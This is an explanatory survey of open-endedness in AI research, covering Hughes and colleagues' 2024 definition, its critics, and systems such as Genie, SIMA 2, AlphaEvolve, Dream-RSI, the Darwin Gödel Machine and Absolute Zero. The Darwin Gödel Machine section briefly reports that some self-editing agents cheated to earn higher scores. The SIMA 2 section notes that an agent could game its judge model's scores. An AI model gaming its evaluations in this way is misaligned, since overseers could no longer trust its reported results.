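A system can also be open-ended for a limited time. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone who reads ever more difficult Wikipedia articles. Each article helps with later ones until the reader's memory is full. A reader who has then forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, and the sequence stops being learnable. For such cases they introduce a time horizon, τ, up to which a system counts as open-ended. (The novelty condition needs some adjustment here, since the hardest artifact before the horizon has no harder one after it.)

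Hughes and colleagues put AdA's horizon at about one month of training, because its novelty then starts to level off. They attribute this to the limited variety of its tasks and the size of its network. The month is a rough guess at best, since AdA's training run lasted about that long and AdA was still improving when it ended. Nobody asked people to predict AdA's next skills, as the definition requires. The other verdicts also rest on argument, although Hughes and colleagues suggest measuring open-endedness by collecting human judgements, using language models as judges, or training a program to predict the artifacts.

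Hughes and colleagues use the foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, such as a large language model, as an example of a system that is not open-ended. If its training data are fixed, the model has learned their distribution, so an observer can learn it too. After that, the model is like the noisy television. However, they note that developers regularly retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions with people. A model's output also depends on its context, the text it is responding to, and this might let it combine ideas in new ways without end if something outside the model could check the results.

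The comparison is uneven because the observers differ. AlphaGo, AdA and POET count as open-ended for a human observer, while foundation models fail to qualify for an observer who can model their entire training data, which no human can. AlphaGo would also fail for an observer with similar powers in Go. Hughes and colleagues accept that a foundation model may seem open-ended to people if the subject is broad enough, because human memory is limited.

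### The perfect player and the average player

The paper includes such an observer, an oracle that knows a Nash equilibrium strategy for Go. The oracle judges each policy from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, by how well it does against that strategy. No policy can beat that strategy, so the oracle never finds anything novel.

AlphaZero's play becomes novel to an average human player earlier in training than it does to an expert. But its style eventually becomes so unusual that the average player can no longer work out how to improve by studying it. At that point AlphaZero is no longer learnable, and therefore no longer open-ended, for that player, although it is still getting stronger. A single training run can therefore be open-ended for an expert but not for a perfect or an average player. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system remains open-ended only while it can "educate" its observers.

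They don't think this makes the definition arbitrary, because an experiment can measure the losses for any fixed observer. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if "reasonable" means that their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones. But it is too powerful to settle the matter, because given enough output it would learn to predict any program that doesn't involve chance, so no such program could remain novel to it for ever.

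An open-ended system may also leave large parts of a problem unexplored. Hughes and colleagues cite as an example the attacks that beat AlphaZero-style Go programs with play simple enough for amateurs to copy.

### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

By artificial superhuman intelligence, Hughes and colleagues mean a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Their main argument is short and leaves one step unstated, the third in this version:

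1. A superhuman AI outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks.
2. People and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. No system can outperform people across such a range unless it is capable of open-ended invention too.
4. Therefore a superhuman AI must be open-ended.

A further argument concerns how to build one. Foundation models learn from fixed datasets, and good text and images may soon run out. To keep producing things that are both novel and learnable, a system has to adapt continually to what it has already made and to what its observer has come to believe. Historical records seldom capture that process in full, so a fixed dataset is unlikely to teach it efficiently. Hughes and colleagues think the fastest route is to imitate the scientific method, in which people form hypotheses, test them and build on the results. They expected that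 scaling up models on passively collected data would soon stop paying off. (The systems of 2024–2026 bear on this forecast.)

The third step is the weak one. A frozen copy of KataGo no longer learns, but it still beats every human who doesn't use one of the known attacks. The Go oracle is a clearer case, since nobody can beat it and it never does anything new. Both are narrow, but the definition of superhuman AI doesn't require a broad system to keep learning either. Suppose engineers froze a system on the day it outperformed every human at each of a thousand tasks, from diagnosing diseases to designing bridges. It would be superhuman that day even if it never produced another new policy.

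One possible reply is that the tasks include research, and a system cannot outperform people at research without finding new things. This is a good reply, but it does not require the network to keep changing. AdA uses its memory to adapt to new tasks while its weights stay fixed, and a frozen system that ran experiments and kept notes might count as open-ended in the same way. Without such notes, a frozen system would eventually fall behind as people made new discoveries. Open-endedness therefore seems necessary for a system to stay ahead of people, though it could be ahead of them at a given time without it.

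Another difficulty is that the definition depends on the observer. A superhuman system might make discoveries that people cannot follow, just as the average player cannot follow AlphaZero, and it would then not be open-ended for any human. Hughes and colleagues foresee something like this, noting that such a system might judge itself open-ended for longer than people do. They reply that to be useful and safe, an AI must produce knowledge people can understand. That is a reason to want superhuman AI to be open-ended for humans, but it does not show that every superhuman AI would be.

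"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" also concedes that someone could in principle assemble a dataset from which a model would learn everything it needs. It argues only that anyone is unlikely to be able to do so efficiently in advance, which is too weak a claim to support the word "essential". The remaining claim, that a system which keeps making discoveries people can learn from must be open-ended, is close to true by definition.

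### Four routes to an open-ended foundation model

Hughes and colleagues propose four overlapping ways to build such a system, and say that there may be others.

A reinforcement learning agent's actions influence what it learns from, and in a large domain it needs guidance on what is worth exploring. Methods such as Prioritized Level Replay took this guidance from prediction errors, but a foundation model could instead act as a "proxy observer", steering the agent towards things that people would find novel and interesting. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the building game Minecraft, is an early example. A language model proposes tasks of suitable difficulty and improves the agent's attempts through repeated prompting, without changing the model's weights. The agent saves working skills in a library for later use. Several agents learning together could also keep changing one another's problems,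 as the 2019 manifesto had argued.

In self-improvement, a model generates hypotheses and data beyond what people have given it, tests them with tools such as search engines and calculators, and learns from the results. It needs a practical way to evaluate its own work. By 2024, language models could already criticise and revise their own answers, debug their own code and score their own outputs to provide rewards for training.

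Task generation addresses the manifesto's "problem problem". UED methods and POET kept tasks difficult but learnable in small worlds. Foundation models could extend this to the whole internet, where an agent would carry out tasks on real websites. They could also supply learned world models, such as DeepMind's Genie, which predict the result of each action and can therefore replace a hand-built simulator. Another model would have to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

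Evolutionary search makes small changes to existing solutions and keeps the best. A random change to a sentence or a program usually ruins it, but a language model can make sensible edits and help decide which versions to keep. Researchers had used this approach to improve prompts for language models. Eureka evolved programs that calculate rewards for simulated control tasks, and FunSearch evolved programs that contained new mathematical results. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that both worked in specific domains and that nobody yet knew how to make the approach general.

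All four routes need a reliable way to distinguish good results from bad ones. In POET this was easy, because a walker either crossed the terrain or fell over. A computer can also run a program and score what it does. But a hypothesis about a disease may take years to check, and having a language model judge it interesting doesn't test whether it is true. This is probably the largest gap between the examples and a general system.

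### A random walk passes the test

The definition may also let in too much. The following calculation is this reference's own and does not come from the published debate.

Suppose each artifact is a number, equal to the previous one plus a random step with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The observer knows this rule. The best prediction of X_T is the last number seen, X_t. The error is the sum of the T − t steps in between, and since the steps are independent, their variances add up:

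E[(X_T − X_t)²] = (T − t)σ².

This loss grows with T, which makes the sequence novel, and shrinks as t approaches T, which makes it learnable. With σ² = 1, it matches the losses in the table of invented numbers above. The random walk is therefore open-ended forever, even though the observer knew its rule from the start and has nothing left to discover about it.

A process that never gets far from where it started passes as well. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees. Let X_t be the difference from 20, and suppose that a fixed fraction a of it remains at each step, with a random disturbance added:

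X_{t+1} = aX_t + disturbance, with 0 < a < 1.

The best prediction of X_T is now a^(T−t) X_t. The expected squared loss is

σ² (1 − a^(2(T−t))) / (1 − a²).

If a = ½ and σ² = 1, the losses for the next four values are 1, 1.25, about 1.31 and about 1.33. The losses keep rising toward 4/3 without reaching it, which is enough for novelty. Each new reading also improves the forecast, so the temperature of an ordinary room counts as open-ended. Requiring the losses to grow without bound would exclude the room but not the random walk.

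The noisy television fails because its past frames don't help predict the next one. In a random walk, the latest value is informative for a while and then goes out of date. The learnability condition does not distinguish such short-lived information from a pattern the observer can reuse, such as a principle of aircraft design.

The same gap affects one of the paper's examples, POET. Hughes and colleagues call it novel because mutations are unpredictable, and learnable because each mutation is small. A random walk through the space of terrains would have both properties without any walkers. POET is more interesting because its walkers acquire skills and it rejects terrains that are too easy or too hard for them.

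Hughes and colleagues could answer that the choice of loss determines what counts as interesting. An observer who cares about how a process works, rather than its current value, would count only mistakes about the rule the process follows. If the observer already knows the rule, the loss is always zero, so neither the random walk nor the room is novel.

This answer works, but it makes the distinction between interesting and trivial systems depend mostly on the choice of loss, even though the paper criticised earlier accounts for leaving "interesting" vague. The observer also has to choose the loss before knowing the system. A trader has good reasons to care about share prices, which behave much like random walks. For this trader, the stock market would be open-ended even if it produced nothing but prices.

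Another answer could draw on the paper's suggestion to subtract from the loss an estimate of the part due to pure chance, since in practice the observer can only estimate averages. For an observer who knows the rule, this would reduce the loss to zero for both the random walk and the room. But someone would have to separate chance from ignorance for artifacts as complicated as policies or scientific papers. Evolution and POET also get their novelty from random mutations, so an observer who understood the mutations well enough might have to subtract much of what made these systems look open-ended.

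### Rival definitions

Sigaud and colleagues had proposed a simpler definition a few months earlier, under which an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will still produce something the observer regards as new. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, because there is always at least one more to come.

They acknowledge that trivial processes qualify, such as an agent that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3, or a vehicle that aims for speeds ever closer to its maximum. They suggest that a demanding observer might accept only things that are substantially or interestingly new. They also suggest requiring new kinds of goals as well as new goals, but concede that the new kinds could be trivial too. Testing is also a problem because nobody can wait forever to see whether an agent keeps finding new goals.

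Hughes and colleagues consider their version more precise because it defines "new" as hard to predict for an observer who learns. The table compares the two definitions for an observer who knows the rule behind each process and uses squared error. Under the 2023 definition, this observer counts any number that has not occurred before as new.

| Process | 2023 definition | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
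| Counting 1, 2, 3 and so on | Open-ended | Not open-ended, since the observer predicts every number |
| Independent random decimals | Open-ended | Not open-ended, since later numbers are no harder to predict |
| Random walk | Open-ended | Open-ended |
| Room temperature | Open-ended | Open-ended |

The later definition removes two kinds of trivial process and leaves the others.

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, approached the subject from artificial life. They took open-endedness to mean the continual production of novelty and asked what a world needs to sustain it. They proposed four necessary conditions:

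- Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and it must not be trivial. On Earth, an organism has to grow and maintain working reproductive organs.
- New individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion. Giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees.
- Individuals must decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world.
- Nothing in the way the system represents individuals may limit how large and complex they can become.

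They tested the second condition in Chromaria, a simulated world of coloured creatures. Each creature starts in the middle and has one chance to settle. It succeeds, and may reproduce, only if the colours around it roughly match its own. At first the only suitable places are along the coloured border, but settled creatures add new colours, and later creatures can settle among them.

In a control version, the creatures could not sense one another, so earlier ones opened up no new places. The researchers ran each version five times in each of two worlds, for 50,000 reproductions per run. All the normal runs, and none of the control runs, spread well beyond the border and produced new groups of creatures. The variance in the creatures' positions, which measures how varied their behaviour was, was about 1,273 in the normal version and 380 in the control in one world, and 1,579 and 625 in the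 other. The experiment supports one of the four conditions in one kind of world. Soros and Stanley leave open whether all four together would be enough.

Hughes and colleagues see parallels between the 2014 conditions and their own definition. They treat learnability as a general form of the minimal criterion, and novelty as the counterpart of new opportunities and unlimited complexity. The parallels are loose, because the 2014 conditions concern how a system works, while the 2024 conditions concern only how predictable its output is. A random walk fails the 2014 conditions because it has no individuals and nothing in it reproduces. AlphaGo and a research laboratory do not reproduce either. To include such cases, Hughes and colleagues dropped the requirement that the system evolve, and as a result their definition also includes the random walk.

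Trivial systems may also satisfy detailed conditions for open-endedness. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) describes a 2019 paper by Hintze in which a simple evolving program supposedly met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. Hintze concluded that researchers should work on defining complexity and diversity instead of pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor welcomed better definitions but insisted that open-endedness was worth studying for its own sake.

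### Criticism and refinements, 2024–2026

Other researchers soon adopted the 2024 definition. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, chose it because it suits machine learning and excludes unintelligible output such as television noise. They note that the definition is subjective, and they place real systems on a continuum from static to fully open-ended. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and argues in an appendix that the method meets the definition.

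*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) reports that no measure of open-endedness has won general acceptance. *TerraLingua* (2026) suggests that this is because most definitions require researchers to decide in advance which aspects of a system to analyse, while open-ended systems produce novelty in ways that nobody can fully anticipate. This objection applies to the rule that the observer must fix the loss before knowing the system. For example, someone in 1900 who judged inventions by how much they improved horse-drawn transport would have missed most of what made the aeroplane new.

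*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) offers a possible way to deal with random walks. It introduces epiplexity, a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that allows the shortest overall description of the data within the observer's computing budget. It excludes whatever still looks random to the observer. A random walk should score low however long it runs, because a very short model captures its rule and the rest is chance. A sequence of scientific theories should score higher. A high score does not show that the structure is useful for any particular task. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the measure to language models that train on their own output, and argues that the data must be neither too simple nor too hard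 for the model that learns from them.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, criticise the 2024 definition because an agent may keep producing novel and learnable policies without learning anything that helps it perform better. They propose to measure useful information instead, and they start with bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward.

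Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the agent's choice of action. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to earn ρ on average:

B_ρ = inf I(θ; A), over all choices A with an expected reward of at least ρ.

I(θ; A) is the mutual information between θ and the action A, or how much the choice of action reveals about θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

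Three bits are enough to identify the best of eight slot machines. An agent could keep measuring the payouts more precisely, but it would have no use for the extra information, so the environment is not open-ended. An endless row of unrelated machines is not open-ended either, because the average reward grows at most logarithmically with the number of plays, even if the rewards have no upper limit.

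Zhu and Van Roy then construct an open-ended environment. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each of which adds an unknown amount to the reward. These amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about 16 per cent of the switches increase the reward. The agent may turn on any finite number at once. To earn more, it needs further information to find more helpful switches. An agent that considers only the first 100 switches can never use more than 100 bits. Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a random guess consistent with the evidence, fails because its guess always includes infinitely many untested switches that appear helpful. A version that starts with a few switches and gradually considers more succeeds. A variant with rewards of only 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so rewards need not grow without limit.

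A random walk that an agent only watches would not count under this definition, because there is no reward for the agent to improve. But the definition so far covers only bandits, in which actions have no lasting effect on the world. The successful method also needs a schedule for when to consider more switches. Finally, the definition requires a reward, which fixes in advance what counts as improvement. Soros and Stanley deliberately left any such measure out of their conditions, because nobody knows beforehand which discoveries will lead to further ones.

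## Generated worlds, program evolution and language-model self-play, 2024–2026

While some researchers argued over how to define open-endedness, others built systems along the routes Hughes and colleagues had proposed. DeepMind trained agents in worlds generated by a neural network and used language models to evolve programs. Groups elsewhere had language models set their own problems or play games against themselves. These systems differ most in how they evaluate results.

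### Genie and worlds learned from video

People had to write the program that built XLand's worlds. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model, Genie, to generate worlds, using recordings of 2D platform games. Genie can turn a single image into a scene that a person can play.

Videos on the internet rarely record which buttons the player pressed, so Genie has to infer the actions from the pictures. It has three parts:

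- The tokenizer compresses the video into codes that are easier to predict than pixels.
- The latent action model looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and describes the change with one of eight codes. A second network then has to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and that code.
- The dynamics model learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code.

Suppose a character is standing at a ledge. The earlier frames don't show whether it will jump or turn back, so the second network can only get this information from the code. Training therefore favors codes that contain it. Because there are only eight codes, a code cannot describe the whole image, and similar movements end up sharing the same one.

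After training, the player chooses the codes. They are unlabelled, so a new player must learn what each one does, as with an unfamiliar game controller. Bruce and colleagues found that each code had a consistent effect across images.

The final model had 10.7 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 hours of video. It also worked with hand-drawn sketches and photographs, which looked quite unlike its training data. But it processed only 16 frames at a time, at ten frames a second, so its memory covered less than two seconds.

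DeepMind's later Genie models generated worlds that lasted longer. Genie 2, announced in December 2024, generated 3D worlds that lasted up to a minute, though most of the published examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds. Genie 3, from August 2025, creates worlds from a text description, runs in real time and keeps the worlds consistent for a few minutes.

### SIMA 2 and self-generated tasks

A generated world has no built-in score to show whether an agent has succeeded. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) used Google's Gemini models to supply both the tasks and the scores. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a small Gemini model that sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing commercial 3D games, then by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

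Without this training, the small Gemini model succeeded at 3.2 per cent of tasks and the larger Pro model at 7.0 per cent, despite considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its 2024 predecessor and came close to human players in the games it had trained on. However, it scored about 15 per cent lower than the original Gemini model in mathematics and about 20 per cent lower in science.

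To improve further without human players, SIMA 2 repeats four steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the scene and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A second Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on the scored attempts. The task setter sees the results and can concentrate on weak skills.

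The researchers first tested this method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that they had kept out of the earlier training. They used a fixed list of tasks, such as "Gather the berries", to measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it succeeded at all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game.

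The model that produced these scores had also provided the training signal, so an agent could score well by learning what that model rewards without getting better at the tasks. Another test gives better evidence. The researchers trained an agent on tasks that the task setter chose, then gave it step-by-step instructions for advancing in ASKA. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

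The SIMA Team also trained SIMA 2 in city scenes generated by Genie 3 and tested it in generated natural landscapes. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. Most of these tasks involved navigating to an object, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom. The team calls this a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general world model.

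SIMA 2 comes closer than XLand to solving the manifesto's "problem problem", because nobody has to write a world generator or a scoring rule for each goal. But like AlphaStar, SIMA 2 first learned from recordings of people playing, and the loop improved the skills it had learned that way.

The 2024 paper also proposed training agents on the whole internet. Google may now be trying something similar with Mirror Web, which a headline on the German site GoogleWatchBlog describes as a copy of an entire internet for AI agents to train in.

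### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In program evolution, a language model proposes changes to a program, a computer scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, used this method to search for cap sets, collections of points in which no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points; the largest previously known had 496.

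Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its more general successor. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied.
3. A Gemini model proposes an edit by quoting a piece of the old code and writing its replacement.
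4. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it. It can start with easy tests to weed out bad programs cheaply.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve can edit files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve also benefited from larger language models. When the researchers removed evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, AlphaEvolve's results were clearly worse.

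AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The method works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4-by-4 case. Before AlphaEvolve, methods with fewer than 49 either worked only in special number systems or could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

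AlphaEvolve started with a standard search program and improved it through 15 successive changes. The improved program then found this method.

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Many improvements were tiny. For example, it lowered the bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

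*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a follow-up by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. People still have to define success in a form that a computer can check, so AlphaEvolve leaves the hardest part of the 2024 proposal unsolved. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that require manual experiments.

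AlphaEvolve's method also works without DeepMind's own models. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### AlphaEvolve's effect on Google's own systems

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve the software and chips on which it trains and runs AI models.

| Target | Reported result |
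|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication code used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average |
| Gemini's total training time | 1% shorter as a result |
| Assignment of jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
| Attention code used to run a large model | 32% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed |

The data-centre result shows how simple an evolved program can be. A machine wastes capacity if it runs out of memory while its processors are idle, or the other way round. For each machine, let c be the share of its free processing power that a new job needs, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine this score, and the job goes to a machine with a high one:

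score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

If a job needs half of a machine's free processing power and half of its free memory, the machine scores −3. If the job needs half of the free processing power but a tenth of the free memory on another machine, that machine scores −5.8. The rule therefore ranks the first machine higher, where the job uses both resources evenly.

The 23 per cent speed-up in the matrix code and the 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time are consistent if that code accounts for about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped to speed up its own training, but the effect was small. Even if every new generation of Gemini saved another 1 per cent, training would be only about 10 per cent shorter after ten generations. The saving in engineers' time was larger, since the optimisation took days instead of months. The circuit improvement mattered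 less than it seems, because other design software later found the same change independently.

DeepMind reported further uses a year later, in *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken months. It also reduced extra writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20 per cent, and errors in a system that detects genetic variants by 30 per cent. These are the company's own claims, and most lack the detail needed to check them. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release for Google's cloud customers, and report that AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026.

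### Dream-RSI

AlphaEvolve's search strategy is fixed. A system that learned from experience where to search might waste fewer attempts, but testing a strategy normally means running a whole new search. In *Dream-RSI*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a way to test strategies with fewer resources. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable successors.

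Dream-RSI records each search as a tree of attempts, storing each attempt's score and the attempt it continued. A short program, the exploration policy, controls which attempts to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop. After a search, an AI agent rewrites this program and tests each version on the recorded trees. These tests take little compute because every score is already known.

Suppose a recorded search has three branches with four attempts each, and the best result is the last attempt in the second branch. A policy that takes the branches in turn reaches it on the 11th attempt. One that finishes each branch before starting the next reaches it on the 8th. If a policy finds the best result after n of the B recorded attempts and stops there, its basic score is

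(B − n) / B,

which is 1/12 for the first policy and 4/12 for the second. The full score also covers policies that settle for a slightly worse result at a lower cost, and it rewards running attempts in parallel. The best policy then directs the next real search, whose tree joins the collection.

The new policy can never do worse than the old one on the recorded trees, because the old one is among the candidates. But the recordings contain only attempts that earlier policies made, with no results for unexplored directions, so a policy that does well in replay may still fail in a new search.

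The researchers compared Dream-RSI with an otherwise identical system that kept its first policy. In the table, Lasso is a standard statistical method, and a call is one attempt by the AI agent.

| Task | Fixed policy | Dream-RSI |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs for graphics chips | Baseline | Similar speed with 1.8 and 2.4 times fewer attempts |
| Two other programs for graphics chips | Baseline | 1.4 and 2.1 times faster with similar effort |
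| Lasso program, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,587 ms after 550 calls | 2,931 ms after 317 calls |
| Lasso program, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2,517 ms after 3,200 calls | 2,351 ms after 1,879 calls |
| Sums and differences (higher is better) | 1.1440 | 1.1454 |
| Autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.4560 | 1.4564 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |

Dream-RSI usually saved effort, but it did not always find better solutions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, its Lasso program was faster on average only because of one of the six datasets, and was slower on the other five. In another test, Dream-RSI improved the software around a language model, raising the model's score on a set of computer tasks from 72 to 81 per cent. The researchers did not run a fixed-policy comparison for that test because they estimated it would cost more than $100,000.

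News reports such as Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* present Dream-RSI as DeepMind research. Four of its 17 authors work at DeepMind, and most of the others work elsewhere at Google.

The name Dream-RSI overstates what the system does. The system gets better at searching by changing its exploration policy, but the language models and the agent that rewrites the policy stay the same, so it does not get better at improving its search.

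Claims of recursive self-improvement have become common. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence for them, covers at least 14 papers from September 2026 alone, including Dream-RSI.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code, comes closer to a system that improves its own ability to improve. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, including Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, published it in 2025. The agent's language model stays fixed, but the code around the model can change, including the tools the agent uses to read and edit files.

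The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round, it picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent looks at records of its failures, proposes a change to its own code and carries it out. The new agent then takes a programming test and joins the archive if it still works as a coding agent. Weak agents can stay, since a change that seems useless now may help a descendant. Experiments with POET had likewise shown that a walker could need skills learned on another terrain.

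After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Among other changes, the agents had added more precise editing tools and learned to generate several solutions and choose among them.

The full system did better than a version that always modified the latest agent instead of keeping an archive, and better than one that always used the original agent to make the changes. The second comparison is more important because it suggests that agents that were better at coding also made better changes to themselves.

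The system selected agents by their results on these same benchmarks, so some of the gain may be specific to the tests. It also assumes that skill at fixing software carries over to redesigning an agent. This is plausible for a coding agent, but less so for one that diagnoses diseases. (Some of its agents also cheated to earn a higher score, which is a problem for the safety of such systems.)

### Absolute Zero

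In language-model self-play, unlike in program evolution, the model's weights change as it learns from problems or opponents it supplies itself. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to both propose and solve programming problems, without any problems written by people.

Each problem consists of a short program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver sees two of these and has to find the third. For example, a program might double every number in a list and then reverse the list, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives [6, 4, 2]. This makes three kinds of problem:

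- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given several inputs and outputs, write the program.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The model, acting as proposer, sees some of its earlier problems and writes a different one.
2. A computer runs the program to check that it works and always gives the same result. The run also supplies the correct answer.
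3. The model, acting as solver, attempts the problem several times, and the computer checks its answers.
4. The solver earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate p. It is 1 − p if p is above 0, and 0 if the solver never succeeds.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

A problem that the solver always gets right earns the proposer nothing, and neither does one that it always gets wrong. The proposer earns most from problems that the solver manages only rarely. This differs from the learning potential p(1 − p), which is highest at a success rate of one half:

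| Solver's success rate p | Proposer's reward | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training started with a single program that returns its input unchanged. A coding model with 7 billion parameters then improved by 10.2 percentage points, to an average of 50.4 per cent on standard tests of programming and mathematics. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its mathematics scores rose more than its programming scores, although this training used only programs.

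Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion parameters improved by 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion improved by 13.2. A model from a different family, Meta's Llama, gained only about 3 points.

"Zero data" refers only to this last stage of training. The models had already learned programming and mathematics from huge amounts of human text and code.

### SPIRAL

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) went back to self-play in competitive games. A language model played both sides of three simple games: tic-tac-toe, a poker game with three cards, and a negotiation over resources. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward was the result of the game.

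Some games favour one side, which is a problem when a model plays both. SPIRAL corrects for this by subtracting each role's average score from the result. For example, if the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 points and the second −0.3, a 1-point win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, for whom winning is harder. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning before its moves.

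A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on the poker game improved by 8.6 percentage points on mathematics tests and 8.4 on general reasoning tests. It did better than the same model trained to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger player. Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits useful in both settings, such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had shown little such transfer to other tasks after hundreds of millions of games. The language model, however, had trained on a great deal of mathematics before it started playing poker.

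### New skills or better use of old ones

These gains could mean that self-play teaches a model something new, or that it makes the model use what it already knows more reliably. One way to tell the difference is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already find the solution before training.

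In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues applied this test to models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at the chip company Nvidia reported the opposite for some tasks. After much longer training on more varied problems, their model solved puzzles that the original had failed in every attempt.

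Another result makes the gains from self-play harder to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. The main results of both Absolute Zero and SPIRAL come from Qwen models, so part of their improvement may have little to do with the quality of the problems or the games.

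The evidence mostly suggests that self-play sharpens small language models' existing skills, but it does not show that self-play can never teach new ones. AlphaGo's successors learned Go from scratch by self-play, and SIMA 2 learned tasks in ASKA that it had consistently failed. AlphaEvolve produced programs that were new to everyone, although its language models did not change.

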